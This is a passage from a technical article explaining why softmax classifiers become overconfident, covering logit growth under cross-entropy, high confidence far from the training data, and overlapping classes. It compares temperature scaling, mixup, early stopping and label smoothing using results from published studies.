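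The growth also depends on the loss function. Squared error is smallest when the outputs equal the labels, so minimizing it does not drive the outputs to infinity. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compared the two losses in small predictive-coding networks, which use a learning method inspired by neuroscience. The logit vectors had an average length of 11.5 under cross-entropy and 0.78 under squared error.

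### Larger logits and wrong probabilities

Growing confidence isn't necessarily overconfidence. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) uses the growth of gaps as intuition for extreme confidence, which "does not by itself imply poorer calibration". Calibration gets worse when confidence on new pictures rises faster than accuracy.

*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) splits the logits into a direction, which determines the ranking of the classes and therefore accuracy, and a scale. Growth in scale alone leaves accuracy unchanged but acts like a lower temperature, making the model more confident in its right and wrong answers alike. Doubling the scale squares the odds between any two classes, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. Under Soudry and colleagues' theorem, the direction converges while the scale keeps growing.

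They also prove a consequence for held-out data. If the final direction misclassifies even one picture in a validation set, the loss on that set eventually grows at least as fast as $\log t$. They saw the same pattern in a convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without a weight penalty:

| Passes through the data | Length of weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
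|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The validation loss more than doubled even though the network made fewer mistakes. If mistakes account for nearly all of the loss, the average loss per mistake rose from about 4 to about 13. A loss of 13 means the network assigned the true class a softmax value of about two in a million.

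Soudry and colleagues say that the rising loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse", and they recommend using the error rate to decide when to stop training. That is good advice for someone who only needs the top class, but if the softmax values are read as probabilities, the model looks considerably worse after 4,000 passes than after 50.

The theorem doesn't fully explain this experiment because all the network's layers were trained together. The proof covers the last layer of a deep network if the features feeding into it stop changing and separate the classes. It also covers training any single layer, provided the loss goes to zero and the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off. The direction can also depend on the optimizer. In one of the paper's small examples, Adam fitted every training point too but settled on a different direction. The gaps grow under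 a wider range of methods, since any method that brings cross-entropy to zero must send every training gap to infinity.

### Inputs far from the training data

Confidence can also approach 100% in a network whose weights are fixed. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. VGG19 is such a network, and the proof covers its convolutional and pooling layers.

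For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, $z = Vx + a$, in which the matrix $V$ has a row $v_k$ for each class. There are finitely many patterns, so the space of possible inputs divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own $V$ and $a$. (Max pooling adds more regions but doesn't change the argument.)

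Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it later. With only finitely many regions to cross, the line must eventually stay in a single one. From there on, the gap between classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

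The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ wins, and its lead over every other class grows linearly with $\alpha$. If the lead in a two-class network is $0.4\alpha + 0.1$, for example, the confidence is 62% at the original input, 98% at ten times the input and 99.97% at twenty times. The lead grows much more slowly during training, increasing only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows of $V$ in any region. If the top two classes had identical rows, the gap between their logits would stay constant, and so would the ratio of their probabilities, however far the input moved. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, since it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. The conclusion holds for "almost any" input because exact ties for the largest $v_k \cdot x$ are possible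 but have probability zero.

Temperature scaling doesn't help here, because a logit gap that goes to infinity still does so after division by a fixed temperature. Not all softmax classifiers have this problem, though. Hein and colleagues prove that in radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centered on the training examples, the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$ far from all the examples, because the bumps shrink toward zero and the logits become equal.

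Images can't move arbitrarily far away, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats it. The theorem therefore proves nothing directly about valid images. It also doesn't imply that confidence rises steadily along the way. VGG-16's rising confidence in a brightened photograph is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it.

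Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up random noise images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, before the network reached 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range and counted how many the network still classified with confidence above 95%. They repeated the test on networks they had trained to give low confidence on noise.

| Training data | Median factor, standard | Above 95% after clipping | Median factor, noise-trained | Above 95% after clipping |
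|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0% |

So the limit on pixel values gave the standard networks almost no protection in this test. The clipped images are rather strange, though, because at a factor of 8.1 about seven in eight pixel values hit the maximum, leaving a mostly white picture with scattered darker specks. The noise-trained networks show that the theorem allows much better behavior on valid images. They eventually reached 99.9% confidence, as the theorem requires, but on MNIST only at a factor in the quadrillions.

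### Overconfidence without an oversized model

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) show in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that modern networks' capacity to memorize their training data, a common explanation for overconfidence, can't fully account for it. They study logistic regression, a two-class softmax classifier with a single layer, under conditions that should favor it. The labels come from a logistic model with some true weight vector $w_*$, and there are many more training examples than weights. The data aren't separable, so the loss has a finite minimum, and the classifier finds it.

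The remaining assumptions are that the features are independent and normally distributed, that training uses no weight penalty, and that the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ both go to infinity with a fixed, small ratio $d/n$. Under these conditions, the classifier is overconfident at every confidence level between 50% and 100%, by roughly $d/n$ times a factor that depends on the level.

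To see why, let $\hat{w}$ be the fitted weights and $\theta$ the angle between them and the true ones. Among all inputs to which the classifier gives a probability $p$, the true probability is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w_*\rVert \cos\theta}{\lVert\hat{w}\rVert}\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w_*\rVert \sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a logit gap into a probability, $\sigma^{-1}$ does the reverse, and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Fitting adds a little random error in each of the $d$ directions, which makes $\hat{w}$ longer than $w_*$ and turns it slightly away from $w_*$. Both changes shrink the fraction in front of $\sigma^{-1}(p)$, so the true gap is on average smaller than the one the classifier reports. The term with $Z$ is the part of the true gap that the classifier misses because $\hat{w}$ points in the wrong direction.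 It averages to zero, but $\sigma$ flattens as it rises towards 1, so a gap below the average lowers the probability by more than a gap equally far above the average raises it.

Suppose the true weights have length 1, the fitted weights have length 1.3, and the angle between them has a cosine of 0.84. When the classifier gives 90%, its gap is 2.2, but the true gap averages only 1.4, which corresponds to 80.5%. The $Z$ term lowers the average true probability further, to about 79%, so most of the error in this example comes from the scale and angle of the weights.

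In simulations with 100 features, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every ratio they tried, from 100 examples per feature down to four, and it worsened with fewer examples. The measured curves nearly matched the theoretical ones. They also fitted a one-layer softmax classifier to the pixels of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes. The classifier was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a softmax model, for which it had the correct form.

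The result depends on letting $d$ grow along with $n$. In classical statistics, $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, and the calibration error at a given level is then about equally likely to be positive or negative. The direction of the error can also reverse if a different curve takes the place of $\sigma$, both in generating the labels and in making the predictions. Bai and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the classifier is overconfident wherever the curve bends downward. They then construct a curve that bends upward just above 50%:

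$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{4\pi}(z - \sin z) \quad \text{for } |z| \le 2\pi$$

With this curve, the classifier is slightly underconfident, but in the simulations only at confidence levels between 50% and 51%. No curve can make it underconfident at every confidence level, because the curve has to flatten before it reaches 1. A two-class softmax always uses the logistic curve, which bends downward everywhere above 50%, so this exception matters little for ordinary classifiers.

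*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) connects this result to the one for separable data. The problem is almost the same, but the labels come from a slightly different curve, the probit. At the paper's noise level, the training data are separable when there are fewer than about 2.4 examples per feature. Below that ratio the weights grow without limit, and an output of 75% can come only from an input almost exactly on the boundary between the classes. The true probability there is 50%, so the classifier is overconfident by 25 percentage points. With more examples the error shrinks, but it levels off at about a tenth of a percentage point because the classifier assumes the wrong curve.

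Overconfidence can be avoided even when data are scarce. Clarté and colleagues also analyze a Bayesian classifier, which averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors according to how well they explain the same training data. It is perfectly calibrated at every confidence level, but it requires knowing how the data were generated. Logistic regression uses a single weight vector and doesn't account for others that fit about as well.

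### Early stopping, weight penalties and large datasets

Whether a real network ends up overconfident depends on where its scale stops growing. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for a simple case with two equally common classes whose features follow bell curves of the same shape. In this case, a linear classifier is calibrated when the length of its weight vector, its "confidence level", equals its "expertise level", which measures how closely its direction matches the best one. A classifier with a 10% error rate has an expertise level of about 2.6. If its weight vector is twice that long, its predicted odds are the square of the correct odds, so it predicts 98.8% when the true probability is 90%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 corrects this exactly, but training does not force the two levels to match.

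Stopping training early can bring a classifier's probabilities closer to the true ones. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) consider noisy labels and at least as many features as training examples. They prove that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the amount of training data grows. If it runs forever, every output goes to 0 or 1 while the true probabilities stay in between, so some calibration error always remains. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice. The usual substitute is to stop when the validation loss is lowest, but Berta and colleagues find that this is a compromise, because in their theoretical model and in image classifiers, calibration is often best earlier in training,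 while the model's ability to separate the classes is still improving.

Weight decay works similarly, by penalizing long weight vectors. Wu and colleagues prove that stopping after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ gives weights roughly similar to those from a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. The ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. In the shirt example, ten steps give a weight of 2.3. The matching penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a weight of 1.6 and a confidence of 84%, which is too low if the true probability is 90%. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the confidence is 97%, which is too high.

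In Clarté and colleagues' model, too, a weak penalty leaves the classifier overconfident and a strong one makes it underconfident. Choosing the penalty with the lowest validation loss usually gave better calibration than choosing the one with the lowest validation error. But with the penalty chosen by loss, the Bayesian classifier's probabilities varied more among inputs to which the trained classifier gave 75% confidence, so the 75% was not necessarily a better estimate for any particular input.

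Training on a very large dataset can avoid these conditions. Berta and colleagues note that models trained in a single pass over a huge dataset are often well calibrated without correction. In a single pass, each example is new when the model trains on it, so overconfidence raises the training loss just as it would raise the loss on held-out data. Fine-tuning usually involves many passes over a much smaller dataset, and Berta and colleagues cite several studies in which models lost their good calibration at that stage.

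## Proofs and tests for inputs that two classes share

If a picture is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the right output is 50% for each. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, study networks that report near certainty on such inputs. They prove that temperature scaling can't fix the error when there are many classes, but that a different training method can. The proof covers networks of any depth because its assumptions concern only the logits on and near the training examples.

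They first recorded the logits of trained networks on their training images. On CIFAR-10, the highest logit averaged 14.58 and the second-highest 0.37, a gap that gives odds of about 1.5 million to one between the two classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the averages were 18.62 and 5.46, which gives odds of about 520,000 to one. A training image that could equally well have carried another label would get similar odds if the network fitted its label, because the network is trained on only one of the two labels.

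### Confidence around the training images

Extreme confidence on training images is harmless in itself, because their labels are already known, but it becomes a problem if it extends to new inputs nearby. Chidambaram and Ge tested whether it does in the first version of their paper, *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration* (2023). They trained five network designs for 500 passes over 5,000 images from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For every training image, they measured the distance to the nearest training image with a different label. They then moved the image by a fixed fraction of that distance in each of 500 random directions, and averaged the probability that the network gave to the original label.

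That probability stayed close to 1 out to roughly 0.2 to 0.3 of the distance for every network and dataset. It varied so little that the result must hold around practically every training image. The result also held when the CIFAR-10 labels were replaced with random ones. The true probability of each class is then 10% for every image, so a network that is nearly certain has memorized its training set.

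Chidambaram and Ge find these regions surprisingly large. An attacker can change the predicted class of a CIFAR image by moving it about 0.1 in a well-chosen direction, while the nearest differently labelled image is at least about 10 away. But random directions are a lenient test. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random step of length 2.5 typically moves it only about 2.5/√3072, or 0.045, along any one direction that the attacker might choose. The result looks like the same photograph with some static. A network whose predictions barely change with static may be less confident about a new photograph that resembles an old one. On held-out photographs, the average probability of the correct label was above 90% for several combinations of network and dataset, but the probability varied much more from image to image.

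### Two classes on overlapping intervals

The paper's simplest example uses single numbers as inputs instead of pictures. Class A's numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and class B's between 1 and 3. The classes are equally common, so any number between 1 and 2 is equally likely to come from either. With $k$ classes in total, the others form similar pairs further along the line, at a distance that grows with $k$.

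In a training set drawn from these classes, A's and B's are mixed together between 1 and 2, but no two of them have exactly the same value. A flexible enough network can therefore fit every label, and its cross-entropy loss keeps falling as it gives those labels higher probability. If the training set has an A at 1.502, and the network's confidence extends a little way around each training point, the network will give A a probability near 100% at 1.503. It would give B that probability if the training point had been a B, although the correct probability is 50% in both cases.

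A larger training set doesn't solve the problem. With $N$ training points, the proof draws a neighborhood of radius $k/(2N)$ around each A in the overlap and shows that each neighborhood has at least an even chance of containing no B. As $N$ grows, the neighborhoods shrink, but their number grows at the same rate, so together they still cover a fixed share of the overlap.

Real networks can behave in much the same way. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. Once the network fitted every training label, it also called about 30% of the test cats objects. Calling every cat an animal would have been most accurate. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would reproduce the noise too, and Nakkiran and Bansal prove a general version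 of this result for such classifiers.

If the test cats had the same noisy labels, the network's answers would match them only about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A network that was nearly certain about those cats would then be overconfident by about 42 percentage points. But Nakkiran and Bansal looked only at which class the network chose, not at its softmax values, so their experiment supports the nearest-neighbor part of the argument but doesn't test the confidence part. Their preliminary experiments also suggest that networks trained on fresh samples disagree about an individual image roughly in proportion to its class probabilities. A vote among many such networks could then reveal ambiguity that a single network's output doesn't show.

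### What a single temperature can do

Raising the temperature moves probability from A to all the other classes, including B and classes unrelated to the input. As the temperature increases toward infinity, the probability of every class approaches $1/k$, which is below the 50% that B should have unless $k$ is 2.

Suppose there are ten classes in the interval example, and the network gives the class of the nearest training point a lead of 14.21 over each of the other nine. Half of all inputs fall in an overlap, where this class is right half the time. Elsewhere it is nearly always right, so the network's overall accuracy is about 75%. The best temperature turns out to be 4.3, which brings the confidence down to 75% on every input. The last column of this table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities:

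| Output | Top class | Other possible class, in an overlap | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 99.999% | 0.00007% | 3.2 |
| Temperature of 4.3 | 75% | 2.8% | 0.77 |
| Equal shares for all classes | 10% | 10% | 1.96 |

Before scaling, the network does worse than one that ignores its input. Scaling helps a lot, and the scaled network has an expected calibration error of zero because it is 75% confident and right 75% of the time. But the gap it gives between the top two classes is still wrong on every input. In an overlap, it gives odds of 27 to 1 between two equally likely classes, and outside the overlaps it gives a probability of 75% to a class that is certain.

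The theorem extends this to inputs with any number of dimensions. Under its assumptions, the average divergence is at least $c \log k$ for some positive constant $c$, even if somebody who knows the true probabilities picks the temperature. The classes must be about equally common, and a fixed share of them must overlap substantially with at least one other class, but none with more than a fixed number of others. Inputs must be spread fairly evenly through each overlap. There must also be many classes and far more training examples.

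The network must satisfy three conditions. On every training example, the labelled class leads each of the others by more than $\log k$. This is a mild requirement, because with ten classes a confidence of 53% can be enough. The logits of the remaining classes lie within some constant $C$ of one another. And the logits barely change very close to a fair share of the training examples in each overlap. (The first version states this last condition only for the labelled class's logit, which isn't quite enough. B's logit could jump up right beside an A and produce the correct even odds.)

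Now take an input in the overlap, very close to a training example of class A. Since no other class's logit is more than $C$ below B's, B's softmax value at temperature $T$ can't exceed

$$q_B \le \frac{e^{C/T}}{k-1}$$

For temperatures of 1 or more, this is at most $e^C/(k-1)$. For temperatures below 1, A's lead over B widens, which keeps $q_B$ below $1/k$. B's probability therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$ at any temperature. B is the right label half the time, with a loss of $-\log q_B$, so the average loss on these inputs grows at least as fast as $\tfrac12 \log k$.

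Chidambaram and Ge summarize the theorem by saying that the scaled network is asymptotically no better than random. This is true of how fast the divergence grows with the number of classes $k$, but the scaled network can still be far better than a random guess. In the interval example, its divergence is about $0.22 + \tfrac14 \log(k-1)$, against $\log k - 0.35$ for equal shares. With a thousand classes, that is 1.9 against 6.6. With two classes, the theorem is not useful, because equal shares are exactly right in the overlap. A single temperature still fails in the two-class case, because the logit gap is the same inside and outside the overlap.

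The condition on the remaining logits looks doubtful for CIFAR-100, where the runner-up's average logit of 5.46 suggests that it stands out from the other wrong classes. If it does, a temperature could in principle raise it above the rest, but with logits of 18.62 and 5.46, and zero for the other 98 classes, the runner-up's probability peaks at about 2%, at a temperature of about 5. With the CIFAR-10 averages and zeros elsewhere, it never gets above 10%. So the conclusion seems to hold even if this condition is off by a fair amount, as long as the network responds to a new input in the overlap as it does to its training images.

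### Training on blended examples

Mixup changes the training data instead of correcting the output. It takes two training images, averages them pixel by pixel in random proportions, and averages their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% shirt and 30% T-shirt gets a label of 70% "shirt" and 30% "T-shirt". If $\lambda$ is the first image's share and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two labels, the loss on the blend is

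$$-\lambda \log q_{y_1} - (1-\lambda)\log q_{y_2}$$

When the labels differ, this loss is lowest at $q_{y_1} = \lambda$, so the best logit gap on such a blend is finite, whereas on an ordinary training image a wider gap always lowers the loss. When different blends produce the same input, the best output is a weighted average of their labels.

In the interval example, mixup can produce 1.5 from many pairs, such as an A at 1.2 and a B at 1.9, or an A at 0.5 and a B at 2.8. If $\lambda$ is uniformly random and mixup only blends numbers from the same pair of classes, we can calculate the best output exactly for a very large training set. This output gives B a probability of 50% at 1.5, which is correct, but 25% at 1, where the true probability jumps from 0 to 50%, and 6% at 0.5, which can only be an A. Mixup thus blurs the boundary of the overlap and makes the network a little underconfident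 outside it, but these errors are small compared with odds of a million to one.

Chidambaram and Ge prove that a network minimizing this loss has an average divergence below a constant that doesn't grow with the number of classes. For this to hold, the network must also avoid extreme confidence in the few places no blend reaches, because the loss doesn't constrain it there.

In two or more dimensions, the proof needs a modified form of mixup. Blends of two examples lie on the line between them, and these lines fill no volume, so the loss would leave almost every input unconstrained. The modified version blends $d+1$ nearby examples, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The proof also needs stronger assumptions about the data. Classes that don't overlap must be far apart, and the blends must cover nearly all the regions where real inputs occur, without leaning too heavily towards one class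 in an overlap.

For CIFAR images, this would mean blending 3,073 pictures at once, which is impractical. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that two are enough in practice, because trained networks vary smoothly. Their test with random directions partly supports this. Networks trained with ordinary mixup had much smaller logits and didn't stay nearly certain around the training images.

They also compared mixup with ordinary training on data where the classes were known to overlap. One dataset was drawn from two overlapping Gaussian distributions (bell curves). Others were standard image datasets with some labels changed at random, so that the same kind of picture appears under several labels. On the image datasets, mixup did significantly better than ordinary training on several measures of calibration.

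These experiments probably exaggerate mixup's advantage over temperature scaling, because the fitted temperatures were far from the best ones. Ordinary training followed by temperature scaling had a loss of 4.30 on the two Gaussians and 5.95 on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. An extremely high temperature would have done better, since it gives every class almost the same probability, for a loss of about log 2, or 0.69, with two classes and log 10, or 2.30, with ten. The theorem compares mixup with the best possible temperature, which these experiments don't do.

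### How much real classes overlap

The theorem requires a substantial fraction of inputs to be shared between classes, and image datasets appear at first to have hardly any. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four datasets for the closest pairs of training images with different labels, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest pair was 0.21 apart in CIFAR-10 and 0.74 apart in MNIST. In SVHN, the minimum was 0.09 after three bad examples out of 73,257 were removed. A subset of ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates with different labels. *OCCAM* (2024) reports similarly few such duplicates: none in CIFAR-10, three among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, and eight among 40,000 from ImageNet.

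This is weak evidence against overlap because it concerns finite samples. If somebody labelled the CIFAR-10 images by rolling a ten-sided die, the classes would overlap completely, but nearly all images with different labels would still be far apart, since hardly any two photographs match pixel for pixel. The training points in the interval example never coincide either. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements don't determine the underlying distributions. They conclude only that close images from different classes are rare enough to be missing from the test sets.

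Accuracy gives a better upper limit on the share of images that are true toss-ups between two labels, because no classifier can be right more than half the time on them. The network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 got 8.9% of the validation images wrong, so at most about 18% of those images can be toss-ups, and more accurate networks lower the limit further. In the interval example, the share is 50%. The mechanism can therefore affect only a minority of images in a clean dataset, though these may be the ones where a person most needs the runner-up's probability.

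Collecting votes from several people per image is a more direct way to find ambiguous images. The votes also expose a second problem with temperature scaling, that the usual calibration data give each image only its majority label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images with many human votes, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with the majority labels and 3.18 with the full votes.

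### Networks that don't fit every label

The whole theorem also depends on the network fitting its training labels, including those on inputs that could have belonged to either class. Networks take a while to do this, and *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) explains the delay with a simple linear model. Early in training, the correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient and move the classifier towards the true pattern. As the classifier gets those examples right, they contribute less to the gradient, and the wrongly labelled examples come to dominate it.

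*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when multilayer perceptrons, which are plain fully connected networks, memorize wrong labels. With 20% of the training labels wrong, the network still predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples after five passes through the data. With 80% wrong, it did so for 83%. Accuracy on test data peaked after three to six passes, before memorization began at 10 to 12. Memorization was half complete after 18 to 23 passes, and after 200 the networks had memorized 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

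A network that stops at that peak doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment with cats, stopping early also prevented the network from copying the label noise to the test images. Similarly, in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022), a vision transformer training on CIFAR-10 is well calibrated at first and becomes overconfident once its training error falls below its test error. The paper argues more generally that calibration error on test data is small when the gap between training and test error is small, though it notes exceptions. That relationship fits the good calibration of models trained in a single pass over a huge dataset.

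The change cannot be detected from calibration on the training set. A network that predicts every training label correctly and with near certainty has a calibration error close to zero on those images. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that networks trained with Muon, a recent optimizer, reached nearly zero calibration error on the training data, while their calibration error on the test data stayed high.

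## Experiments that change the training or correct the output

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, got 45% of the test images wrong, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet got only 28% wrong, but its confidence was far too high. LeNet's expected calibration error was 4.9%, and the ResNet's was 16.5%. Something in the newer designs or their training therefore seemed to cause the overconfidence.

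### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

To test depth, Guo and colleagues kept 64 filters in each layer of a ResNet and changed the number of layers. To test width, they kept 14 layers and changed the number of filters per layer. Calibration error grew substantially with both, even where the larger network made fewer mistakes. They also added batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, to a six-layer convolutional network. Its accuracy improved slightly but its calibration got worse, at both low and high learning rates. Finally, they varied the weight decay of the 110-layer ResNet. Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased, well past the value that gave the best accuracy.

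Guo and colleagues plot their results as curves without printed values, so it is hard to say which change mattered most, and they don't claim to have shown causes. Even their smallest ResNets were somewhat miscalibrated. A bigger network seems to make the problem worse without being its only source, which fits the proof that logistic regression is overconfident even with plenty of data and no spare capacity.

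Guo and colleagues tracked test loss and test error while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Both dropped sharply when the learning rate was cut to a tenth of its value after 250 passes through the data. The loss then began to climb, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Soudry and colleagues later saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues also fitted a temperature at each stage of training. The best temperature rose throughout, as expected if the gaps between logits keep growing faster than the evidence for them.

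### What one temperature achieved

Guo and colleagues then corrected the trained networks with temperature scaling. These are some of their results:

| Data | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 22.6% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
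| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Bird species | ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Car models | ResNet-50 | 14.3% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| SVHN | ResNet-152 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | Averaging network | 20.1% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

The error column gives the maximum possible average overconfidence, because a network that is 100% confident in every answer is overconfident by exactly its error rate. The CIFAR-10 ResNet reached about three quarters of that maximum and the ImageNet ResNet about a quarter, although their calibration errors look similar. The figure for SVHN is tiny mostly because the network made so few mistakes.

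Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so the test errors did not change. The ResNet's test loss on CIFAR-100 still fell from 1.50 to 1.04. A temperature above 1 lowers the top class's softmax value on every image, which increases the loss wherever the top class is right. The whole improvement must therefore come from the 28% of images that the network got wrong. The loss on those images fell by at least 1.6 on average, so the true class's softmax value typically rose at least fivefold.

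That is a real improvement in the runner-up's share, but only an average one. With two classes, the temperature with the lowest loss satisfies a single equation, a special case of one that Guo and colleagues derive:

$$\sum_i g_i\,(c_i - q_i) = 0$$

Here $g_i$ is the logit gap on image $i$, $q_i$ is the confidence after scaling, and $c_i$ is 1 if the top class is correct and 0 otherwise. Overconfidence on one image can cancel underconfidence on another, so when classes overlap, a single temperature can leave the confidence wrong on both the shared and the unshared inputs.

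Matrix scaling is a more flexible correction that replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all of them, so in principle it could fix particular pairs of classes, such as by moving "African elephant" and "tusker" closer together. For a hundred classes, though, it has 10,000 weights to fit, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 images to fit them on. The ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100 rose to 25.5% and its test error to 38.8%. On ImageNet the fit never converged. They also tried vector scaling, which has one multiplier per class. The multipliers came out nearly equal, so it did about as well as a single temperature.

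### Label smoothing puts a limit on the gap

Other methods try to stop the gaps from growing in the first place. Label smoothing does this by softening the one-hot label. With $K$ classes and a strength of $\alpha$, the target for the labelled class falls from 1 to $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$, and the target for every other class rises from 0 to $\alpha/K$. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 91% and 1%. The loss on a training image is now lowest at a finite gap between the labelled class and any other class $k$:

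$$z_{\text{label}} - z_k = \log\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The gap is 4.5 in this example and 9.1 with a thousand classes. The right-hand side is the same for every wrong class, so on a photograph labelled "African elephant", the best logit for "tusker" is as far below the correct class's logit as the best logit for "toaster" is.

Suppose the network memorizes one smoothed label on an image that fits two classes equally well. It gives odds of 91 to 1, which is much better than a million to one but still far from even. If it were instead trained on many such images with conflicting labels, its best output for class $i$ would be $(1-\alpha)p_i + \alpha/K$, and both classes would correctly get an equal 46%. Smoothing therefore reduces the overconfidence that comes from memorizing one label, but it doesn't add the missing information that the other class fits equally well.

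In terms of average confidence, it works well. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared it with temperature scaling:

| Task | Network | Plain training | Plain, then temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| English–German translation | Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

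The best strength for label smoothing varies. In *The Devil is in the Margin* (2022), Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with increasing amounts of smoothing. Calibration error was 3.7% without smoothing, 3.2% at $\alpha = 0.05$, 6.5% at 0.1 and 18.0% at 0.3, while accuracy stayed between 65% and 66%. Stronger smoothing lowers confidence, so the rise in error at higher strengths is almost certainly due to underconfidence. The best strength for accuracy can be higher than the best for calibration. In *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes* (2025), Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained with label smoothing reached its best accuracy on CIFAR-10, 95.0%, at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the target for the labelled class is only 55%.

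### What smoothing erases

Müller and colleagues measured how label smoothing affects the difference between two classes' logits. They took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs from CIFAR-10's training set, shifted and flipped each picture in several ways, and recorded the difference between the "airplane" and "dog" logits. Then they estimated how much information this difference carries about which of the 600 pictures the network was given. The estimate would be log 600 if the difference were distinct for every picture, and log 2 if it depended only on the picture's class. The estimate rose quickly at the start of training and then declined. The decline was largest with label smoothing, where the estimate ended slightly above log 2, which means that an airplane that looked a little like a dog had nearly the same logit difference as one that didn't.

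This is probably the most damaging result about label smoothing for the split between the top two classes, because the correct gap between them depends on the image. However, the result comes from training images, on which the network was trained to match its targets. The network's features were much more spread out on held-out images.

Müller and colleagues also plotted the features of three ImageNet classes: toy poodle, miniature poodle and tench, a fish. Without label smoothing, the poodles lay at varying distances from the tench. With it, they lay in an arc, all about equally far from the tench.

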